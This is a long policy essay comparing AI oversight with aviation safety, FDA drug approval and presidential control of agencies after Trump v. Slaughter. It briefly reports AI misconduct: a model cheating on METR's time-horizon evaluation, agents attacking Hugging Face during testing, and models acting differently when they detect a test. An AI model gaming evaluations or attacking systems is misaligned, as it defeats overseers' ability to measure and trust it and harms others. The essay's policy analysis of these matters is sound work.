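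The NTSB investigated the collision largely by elimination, as its chairwoman explains to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Investigators checked the crews' training, health and sleep, the condition of both aircraft, and the weather, and ruled them all out as causes. They found that the controllers were qualified, and that the tower had enough staff that night to separate two jobs its supervisor had combined. They could not rule out alcohol, because the FAA had failed to test the controllers for it, but they found no evidence that any of them had been drinking.

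They then asked why the aircraft had been so close. The helicopter route ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the riverbank at the route's 200-foot limit would have been only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The controller was handling up to 12 aircraft and had earlier felt "a little overwhelmed".

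Investigators also looked at flights that had not crashed. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times. Controllers had proposed moving the route, but the FAA had rejected the idea. The agency could not show that it had carried out the annual reviews its rules required.

The board debated the draft findings in public on 27 January 2026. According to the Homendy statement that opened the meeting, board members and staff had not previously met to discuss them together. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA's placement of the route first in its probable cause, followed by the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other. The helicopter crew, the control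 tower and the Army also contributed, but diversity hiring is not listed as a cause or contributing factor. Almost 70 years after the Grand Canyon collision, pilots were still relying on sight to avoid each other, this time at night over one of the country's busiest airports.

A president can't fairly be expected to know all this within a day, but Trump could have left the question of cause to the investigators, as he did at one point in the briefing. Officials can also act before an investigation is finished. The FAA restricted flights immediately after the crash, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the FAA removed the dangerous part of the route three days after that.

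But the case also shows an institution failing. The FAA had years of data about near misses and did too little with it, and it repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information the board had asked for. The NTSB, which is separate from the FAA, made these failures public even though the president, who nominates its members, had already offered a different explanation and had dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

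### From aircraft to AI models

Near-miss reporting is probably the most useful part of aviation regulation for AI oversight to copy. There were hundreds of close encounters near Reagan National before the collision, and AI agents will probably also cause many small incidents before a large one. Aviation's experience suggests that requiring developers to report incidents would work best if their employees also had a protected way to report them. NASA's role is a good argument against sending these reports to the Pentagon, as the Super Intelligence Force plans to do.

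Somebody then has to read the reports. Controllers at Reagan National filed about 40 a year through one system, and the FAA still missed the danger. Automated monitoring can fail for similar reasons. An alarm warned the tower before the Washington collision, but researchers estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alarms are a nuisance, so controllers learn to take them less seriously. AI companies that rely on software to alert their staff will have to keep false alarms rare.

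A separate investigator would be useful too. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators examined, whereas the NTSB decides what to examine and can demand evidence. The government also needs someone to investigate its own mistakes. Its AI testers work in the Commerce Department, which in 1926 was responsible for both promoting aviation and investigating crashes. If those testers approved a model that later caused serious harm, the department would face the same conflict of interest in investigating it.

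The details of aircraft certification transfer less well to AI. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects thousands of similar aircraft, while an AI model may be obsolete before a year-long investigation ends. An AI model might also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a wing. AI is easier to investigate in one way, because investigators can rerun the same model as often as they like.

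The most important difference between aviation and AI is the size of the worst accident. About 1,000 passengers died in a typical year before the 2000s, according to the aviation data company Cirium. Societies tolerated those losses while regulators and airlines learned from them, partly because a crash rarely killed more than a few hundred people. Most accidents involving AI may be small enough to learn from in the same way, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would not be, so oversight of that danger has to work before the first accident.

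## What does the history of drug regulation show?

Medicines are the best-known products under approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. The regulator therefore has a chance to prevent even the first accident. Congress introduced this system for drugs in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, and both times it took a disaster to get the law passed.

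### A poison that was legal to sell

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. *Elixirs, diluents*, a medical history of the episode, counts 105 deaths. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

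*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law didn't require any, and selling a toxic drug was not a crime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for bottles, and they found all but about six of the 240 gallons; those six had caused all the deaths.

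This case suggests that the government's existing powers over AI may not be sufficient. The FDA used a labelling rule against a poison, much as the Commerce Department used export law against a jailbreak. Neither law suited the problem, and the government was lucky that each happened to apply. Massengill paid a fine of only about $26,000, or roughly $250 for each death, and its owner said he felt no responsibility.

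According to the FDA's *Part II*, an official history, a stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, so a busy or timid reviewer could approve it by doing nothing.

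In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. Kelsey thought the safety data were incomplete. Each time she said so, the company had to submit more and the 60-day review period began again. She also read a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

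By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some American mothers had obtained the drug overseas, and others had received samples the company gave doctors for "investigation".

Kelsey's personal judgement was right when the regulators of 21 countries were wrong, but it mattered only because the law required the company to get her approval and her managers let her keep refusing. She just had to notice that the company had not shown thalidomide was safe, which is much easier than working out that it caused birth defects. Without a law that puts the burden of proof on the developer, a president deciding whether to ban an AI model has the harder job, because the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

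Congress moved more of that burden to drug companies in 1962, when the thalidomide scandal gave Senator Estes Kefauver the votes for the tighter drug laws he had sought for years. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments require a company to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts. They also gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 to review a drug, which can't go on sale until the agency approves it. The efficacy requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a good sedative. Kelsey had used the FDA's existing power to refuse unsafe drugs, as Global Health NOW notes.

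### How a randomised trial corrects clever people

In practice, proving efficacy came to mean running a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which is the usual care or a dummy pill, and then compare the two groups' outcomes.

Suppose 75 percent of patients with some disease survive whatever their doctor does. A doctor who gives a useless drug to 20 of them will see about 15 survive, and may well conclude that it works. If the drug raised survival to 80 percent, the doctor would see about 16 survive. Luck typically changes the total by about two patients either way, so no doctor, however intelligent, could tell from this experience whether the drug worked. Doctors also choose whom to treat. If they mostly give the drug to younger patients, it will look better than it is.

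Random assignment solves the second problem, because the groups then differ in age, wealth and severity of illness only by chance. Recruiting thousands of patients reduces the role of chance. Researchers write down in advance which outcomes they will count, so they can't search the results afterwards for something that looks like success. None of this requires anyone to be brilliant or unbiased. A trial also provides the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein's experts need, which they often don't get from ordinary experience.

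### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump called the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine a "game changer" (Flaherty and Phelps, 2020, *Fauci throws cold water on Trump's declaration*). The next day Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told reporters that the evidence for the drug was only "anecdotal". Trump replied that it might or might not work, but that he felt good about it. "Just a feeling. You know, I'm a smart guy," he added (DW, *Doctor refutes Trump claim about coronavirus treatment*). He made the same argument about AI in his 2026 post.

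On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine. The law allows this if it is reasonable to believe that a product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks, a far lower standard than for normal approval. The FDA limited the authorisation to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

The FDA's (2020) memo withdrawing the authorisation describes the original evidence. The drugs stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients claimed that they improved more than a control group, which it did not describe. A French study found less virus in 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, but patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. The study began with 26 patients on the drug and left six out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. The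 journal retracted the study in 2024.

It would be unfair to blame only Trump, since China and South Korea had reportedly included the drugs in their treatment guidelines and doctors were already prescribing them widely. According to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, 59 percent of one group of 1,376 New York City patients received hydroxychloroquine. But Trump's endorsement made it hard to know whether the FDA had acted freely. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA, the federal office that requested the authorisation, later said he had resisted pressure to make the drugs available even more widely. According to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020), he also objected that some imported tablets came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA said it had tested the tablets. By then Bright's superiors had transferred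 him to another agency.

The RECOVERY trial, run from Oxford, settled the question for hospital patients in about ten weeks. Researchers at 176 British sites randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care, then counted the deaths in each group within 28 days. Everyone knew who was taking the drug, which can distort measurements of pain or mood but hardly affects a count of deaths.

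| | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,561 | 3,155 |
| Died within 28 days | 421 (27.0%) | 790 (25.0%) |
| Left hospital alive within 28 days | 59.6% | 62.9% |

*Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the research, reports a rate ratio for death of 1.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. The drug may therefore have cut deaths by up to 3 percent or increased them by up to 23 percent. The trial doesn't show whether the drug prevented infection or helped people with mild illness, though trials elsewhere found little evidence of either.

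The RECOVERY trial stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug ten days later. FDA scientists had also rechecked the argument from laboratory results. They concluded that the recommended doses would leave far too little of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and a dose large enough to stop it would be toxic. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* notes that the agency acted more than six weeks after it first raised safety concerns.

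The same trial also corrected expert advice. The World Health Organization had recommended against routinely giving steroids to Covid-19 patients. In June, RECOVERY reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

### Operation Warp Speed

Trump's best argument from 2020 is Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme he announced on 15 May. Vaccines usually take many years to develop, partly because companies wait for the result of one trial before paying for the next, and for approval before building factories. The government paid companies to overlap their trials and build factories before approval. It committed roughly $18 billion and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so the doses of any that failed would have been thrown away.

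The White House deserves credit for the urgency and for its willingness to risk wasting money, although Congress provided the funds. Officials who have to justify every failed contract would have found it hard to take that risk on their own. Trump also let the programme draw on the armed forces' experience of moving things quickly.

Other people supplied the expertise. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, and Robert Kadlec, a senior health official, developed the plan. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline, led the choice of vaccine candidates, and General Gustave Perna managed the logistics. Pfizer, whose vaccine was ready first, declined government money for development but accepted a $1.95 billion order for doses. The vaccines also built on years of earlier research.

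The FDA set the rules for the vaccine trials, and in this the White House was a hindrance. The agency asked for placebo-controlled trials showing that a vaccine was at least 50 percent effective. In October it asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. Trump called this "just another political hit job". Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 participants, later recorded 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group.

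Trump was optimistic about both hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines, but only the vaccines worked, so his optimism was not a reliable guide. The FDA required large trials before the public could have the vaccines, but it authorised hydroxychloroquine before it had reliable evidence. The best model for AI from 2020 is therefore a president who spends heavily on testing and lets someone else decide whether the product passed.

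### The cost of caution

A regulator that demands proof also delays drugs that work. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case for this in 1973. About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole decline to the law. He calculated that the loss to consumers equalled a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

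Other researchers replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries with different laws. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States, so American regulation was probably responsible for part of the decline. Counting new drugs also treats the absence of an ineffective drug as a loss. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had cleared before 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman thought doctors would have learned to avoid such drugs anyway, but the example of the 20 patients suggests that they often could not.

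William Wardell, a pharmacologist, popularised the phrase "drug lag" to describe useful medicines reaching Britain years before the United States. One of his examples was practolol, a heart drug that he thought could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Some patients surely died because of the lag. But British doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay spared Americans those injuries, but the FDA was also slow to approve other heart drugs of the same type that proved safe.

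In 1992, after protests by AIDS patients and their supporters, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Those figures suggest that the FDA had been too slow. However, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. The best remedy for a slow regulator was to give it more staff, and the deadline by itself may have done harm.

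This matters for AI because a delayed model could hold up progress in many fields at once. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that such a delay could be worse than delaying a treatment for a disease, and that pre-approval favours big firms, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits. Both points are reasonable, but a few weeks of testing would do much less harm than the years of delay that Wardell complained about, and frontier developers are already among the richest companies in the world.

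### How the FDA gained its authority

Congress gave the FDA its powers, but Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that law explains only part of its influence. Doctors, patients, politicians and companies came to believe that the agency was competent and protected the public. Kelsey's refusal made that belief much stronger. Companies needed FDA approval to sell their drugs because doctors trusted it. They rarely wanted to fight the agency over one drug when they would need it again for the next.

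The FDA could then do more than the law explicitly required. According to Carpenter, its staff were asking for evidence of efficacy in the 1950s, before Congress required it. The agency also shaped the three trial phases that researchers around the world now use, which progress from safety tests in a few people to large comparisons.

A drawback of relying on reputation is that an agency has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. A new AI agency would instead start with no reputation, and companies that know far more about AI could easily make it look foolish.

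### Political control in 2025 and 2026

The FDA is part of the health department, and its commissioner, unlike the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has no legal protection against dismissal. The agency's independence has rested mostly on custom and on the reputation Carpenter described. Trump's second term is testing how much protection those provide.

In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA posts, more than one in six. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the division that answers doctors' and patients' questions about drugs lost between 75 and 90 percent of its staff. By the summer of 2026 the FDA was trying to refill 2,200 positions. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November and that drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with.

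Leadership was even less stable. Beasley's *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* reports that the FDA's main drug-review division had six heads between January 2025 and July 2026. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026 after 13 months. This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026), summarising an Associated Press story, reports that he had angered drug company executives, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups. Makary, who is not a neutral witness because he had just lost his job, later accused the White House of caving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026).

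His temporary replacement was Kyle Diamantas, the agency's head of food and a lawyer who is a friend of Donald Trump Jr. (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton, after she lost support in the Senate over vaccines, access to an abortion drug and flavoured vapes (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026). On 1 December Sara Brenner, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became acting head, the third person to lead the agency in seven months (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

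Politics also seems to have influenced individual decisions. Vinay Prasad, a political appointee who ran the vaccine division, refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, then reversed himself after the company reportedly went to the White House. The president's staff probably fixed a subordinate's mistake, as a defender of presidential control could say, but a small company without contacts in the White House could not have got the same help, and the next company to call might have a worse vaccine. According to a Newsday commentary, the administration has also tied some approvals to political considerations. In 2025, for example, the FDA began offering much faster reviews to certain drugs, including some whose makers had agreed to cut prices. Lower prices are a reasonable goal, but they have no bearing on whether a drug is safe.

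The health department denies all this and says that describing the decisions as political misrepresents the work of its career scientists. The number of approvals so far partly supports the department. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. That total is not unusual, since the FDA approved only 37 in 2022, though the article blames the new administration for the dip. But the number of approvals doesn't measure whether reviewers are missing dangers, because approving a harmful drug such as thalidomide would also increase it.

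Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer division for many years, now considers the agency too political. In June 2026 he said it was at a critical juncture (Vinluan, 2026, *Former FDA Officials*). The lesson for AI is that an expert agency that sits inside a department and whose head the president can dismiss may keep its legal powers and still lose much of what made it useful.

### An FDA for AI?

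*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. It concludes that this approach would suit frontier AI poorly if governments simply copied it from drug regulation.

A regulator that approved AI models the way it approves drugs would have difficulty deciding what it was approving. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers change a model's weights almost every week, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, and customers can adapt the model or connect it to new tools. Nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, let alone estimate their probabilities, whereas a drug trial can at least count deaths. A bad pill also mainly hurts the person who takes it,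 but a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people who have never used the model. The developer, a company that modifies the model and a company that gives it access to customer data may each be responsible for part of the risk.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests. This seems right, because approval is only as good as the evidence behind it. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated, and a drug company with results like that would have to run another trial.

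Some questions about AI would suit a randomised trial. Researchers can give a model to half a group of novices, let the others use only a search engine, and compare how far each half gets with a harmless laboratory task. This is a much better test of whether a model helps amateurs with biology than asking experts for their impressions. Such a trial takes weeks or months, though, and it can't measure what a model might do without being prompted to.

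*Certified Safe* (2024), published the same month as Carpenter and Ezell's paper, was more favourable to approval regulation, recommending that governments seriously consider it, but only after several preparatory steps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system would be legally sound in the United States, and that developers should have to make a case for safety before they begin development. That requirement would correct the drug model's worst flaw for AI, which is that harm can occur before a product is submitted for approval, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* responds to the same kind of problem differently, favouring regulation of the company rather than the model.

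By 2026 AI companies disagreed about whether an evaluator should be able to block a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would require approval. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposes required approval and instead recommends more money for CAISI, the federal testing office, to work with developers who volunteer. That would improve the tests, but Kelsey's review would have achieved little if Richardson-Merrell had been free to ignore it.

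Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that an FDA for AI would be slow, political and open to capture by industry. Yet he thinks the White House's handling of Claude Fable 5 may have been worse. A drug company knows what evidence it has to provide, gets written reasons if the FDA refuses, and can appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections and had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

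## What is the case for keeping AI oversight under the president?

Expert agencies certified the 737 MAX, withheld an advisory panel's doubts about a reactor from the governor of Michigan, and made patients wait years for useful heart drugs. People who know this history can reasonably want someone they elected to be able to overrule such agencies. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's IQ, and the Supreme Court made a large part of it constitutional law in June 2026.

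### Speed

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that the United States needed one president rather than an executive council. He wrote that one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while the members of a council would disagree, delay, and blame each other for the result.

The pace of AI in 2026 makes presidential oversight attractive because a president can act faster than an agency can write a rule. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, was offering Mythos 5 by June, and had Mythos 5.1 in September. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones, which often takes more than a year. An agency that started writing a rule for Mythos Preview in April would probably still be working on it. The export-control letter about Fable 5 bound Anthropic at once. A president can also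 make the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies work on the same problem together, which no regulator can do.

Hamilton's essay also contains a good reply. He wanted speed in carrying out the law, but thought that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement leads to more careful thought. Deciding how dangerous any company's model is allowed to be is closer to making a law than to carrying one out, so on Hamilton's view it should take time, while an order to a company to stop a model that is attacking a hospital should be quick.

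Agencies can also move quickly when the law gives them emergency powers, as the FAA did once it had decided that the 737 MAX was dangerous. Reaching that decision took longer. With AI too, the slow part is usually finding out that a model is dangerous. More testers would speed that up, whoever is in charge of them.

### Answering to the voters

Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) is the best-known modern defence of presidential control. She wrote it as a law professor who had recently worked for President Bill Clinton. It describes how Clinton sent agencies formal directives to write particular rules, then announced the results as his own. Kagan thought this made government more effective, and more accountable because the public could see who was responsible. She argued that agency experts are unelected and have no special competence in the value judgements behind most regulation.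 The decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol despite its jailbreaks involved a value judgement of this kind.

The philosopher David Estlund's democratic objection to expert rule asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls it a fallacy to infer that people should rule because they know more. He thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A group that looks well qualified may also share biases that nobody has identified. Shared bias is a fair worry with AI, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

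Estlund's argument counts just as strongly against Trump's September post. If knowledge doesn't give someone authority, a high IQ doesn't either. Trump has authority over AI because he won an election, and it doesn't depend on his IQ.

Members of Congress are also elected. When they give an agency power over a product, its experts hold that power because elected people gave it to them and can take it back. So Estlund's argument is a reason to reject experts who claim a right to rule, but not a reason to prefer that the president control them rather than Congress.

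Elections are also a weak check on Trump in particular because he can't run again. Voters can punish his party for what happens with AI, but not him personally. They can't judge decisions that are kept secret, either. Clinton announced his directives in public, but Trump's administration hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, and nobody outside it knows whom he threatened with jail.

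But Kagan thought presidents should stay out of formal decisions about the rights of particular parties, where political influence would be unfair. An order about one company's model is more like such a decision than like a general rule, so her article gives the Fable 5 letter little support.

### Capture by the largest companies

Many economists distrust regulators because established companies can use them against competitors. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. It admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less on similar routes.

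An AI regulator could end up doing the same if its licences demanded evidence that only large developers could afford to produce. The largest developers would also supply many of the people who know enough to write the rules.

An agency's independence from the president doesn't prevent industry from capturing it. William Humphrey, whose dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1933 led to the legal doctrine protecting independent agencies, was a former congressman with close ties to the timber industry. In his concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recalls that the FTC had embarrassed that industry with an investigation before Humphrey joined.

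A president can break such an arrangement. Jimmy Carter chose Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977. Kahn loosened its rules, Congress deregulated air fares the next year, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

But companies can capture a president too, and they have only one person to persuade. Trump postponed his order on testing AI models around the time Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks spoke with him about it. A commission with members from both parties at least includes someone with a reason to object in public, as the dissenting member of the Atomic Energy Commission did about the Detroit reactor. Congress can also protect small developers by exempting them. Biden's reporting threshold, for example, applied only to models that took enormous computing power to train.

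Gorsuch, who supports presidential control, worries that a president could use several agencies against a company he dislikes. The company might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but then face an FTC rule against one of its business practices and prosecution for a new offence defined by the securities regulator. An AI developer in that position would have a strong reason to please the president, whether or not doing so made its models safer.

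### China and secret information

Some of the facts that matter most for AI policy are secret, including what American spies know about Chinese models and which American networks foreign hackers have entered. A president can see all of this and weigh it against the results of safety tests. A safety regulator might give too little weight to the danger of falling behind China, because the public would blame the regulator for a disaster but not for a lost lead.

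Presidents also conduct diplomacy. If Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to limit the training of new models, an American regulator that refused to cooperate could wreck the agreement.

These are good reasons for the president to control treaties, export limits and military uses of AI, but weaker reasons for the president to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell to hospitals. Agencies can employ people with security clearances, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Trump had access to secrets and still said, wrongly, that China had no restrictions on AI, an error anyone could have corrected from public documents.

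The argument from secrecy also conflicts with the argument from accountability, because voters can't judge a decision if the reasons for it are secret. Someone else with access to the evidence, such as a congressional committee or a court, has to check it.

### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The 1914 law that created the FTC lets a president dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress later gave similar protection to many other agencies, including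 the NRC.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The president can't carry out every law alone, so he needs officials to help him. They use his power, so he must answer for what they do, and he can't fairly answer for people he can't dismiss. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it created the first departments, and that the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926).

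Roberts then listed what the FTC does under about 80 laws. It makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. He considered all of this executive power. Like Hamilton, he thought having one person in charge lets the public know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Lawyers call this view the unitary executive theory. It holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. The law review article *A President Unbound* concludes that the Court has now embraced the theory.

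Roberts also quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan observed that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Kagan, by then a justice, joined the dissent. This was consistent with her article, where she argued that presidents may direct ordinary departments by default but accepted that Congress could say otherwise.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution mentions removing officials only in connection with impeachment. She also cited *The Federalist 77*, in which Hamilton wrote that a president would need the Senate's consent "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had called removal part of the president's power. Hamilton's writings are therefore weaker evidence for either side than their opinions suggest.

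Sotomayor's practical argument is more relevant to AI. She wrote that accountability to the president is valuable, but so are stability and impartiality, and that Congress had been balancing these aims since it created a railway regulator in 1887. Presidents already had a lot of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss members who did their jobs badly, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. But if a president can fire every member from the other party, rules requiring a bipartisan commission have very little effect. By the time of the ruling, two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

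The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, they ruled 5 to 4 that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The first two national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control because the founders feared political interference with money.

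Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only monetary policy. A similar fear might well apply to AI, but an AI agency has no predecessor dating from 1791.

### What the ruling changes for AI

The ruling changes little about how the government tests AI today. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and presidents could always dismiss the commerce secretary. The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is more vulnerable to presidential pressure, because Trump can now replace any commissioner who pursues it more or less vigorously than he would like.

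Congress probably can't create an AI regulator that makes binding rules, refuses licences and fines companies while also protecting its leaders from dismissal. The Supreme Court left more room for bodies that only investigate and report, noting that such work may merely help Congress, so the leaders of an office that tested models and published the results might keep some protection from dismissal. The law professor Stavros Gadinis's proposal for a private standards board might partly avoid this problem by putting the experts outside the government.

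Congress also has to be more careful about how much power it gives away. As Gorsuch pointed out, a simple majority can give an agency new powers, but a president who now controls the agency will probably veto any attempt to take them back, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Members who give the current president broad powers over AI therefore have to trust the next one with them too.

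### What a dismissal leaves in place

If a president fires the head of an agency, its staff, legal duties, procedures and budget remain, and people can still challenge its decisions in court. In August 2025, for example, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, which he called rigged without offering evidence. The same staff compiled the next month's figures by the same methods, and those were weak too.

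Most civil servants can be fired only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the ruling covers only the officials at the top of an agency. But Roberts wrote more broadly about the president's "subordinates", and left out the reassurance about the civil service that he had given in a similar case in 2010. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert, told the ABA Journal that some of the language was "exceptionally broad". That language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

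The administration was already trying to get that control. It has removed job protections from some employees who work on policy (Law360, *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*), and Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that covers tens of thousands of positions. It has also fired career staff, citing Article II directly. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Chuzi (2026) argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this ruling and another should help other workers who received similar letters, though he represents some of them. In December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

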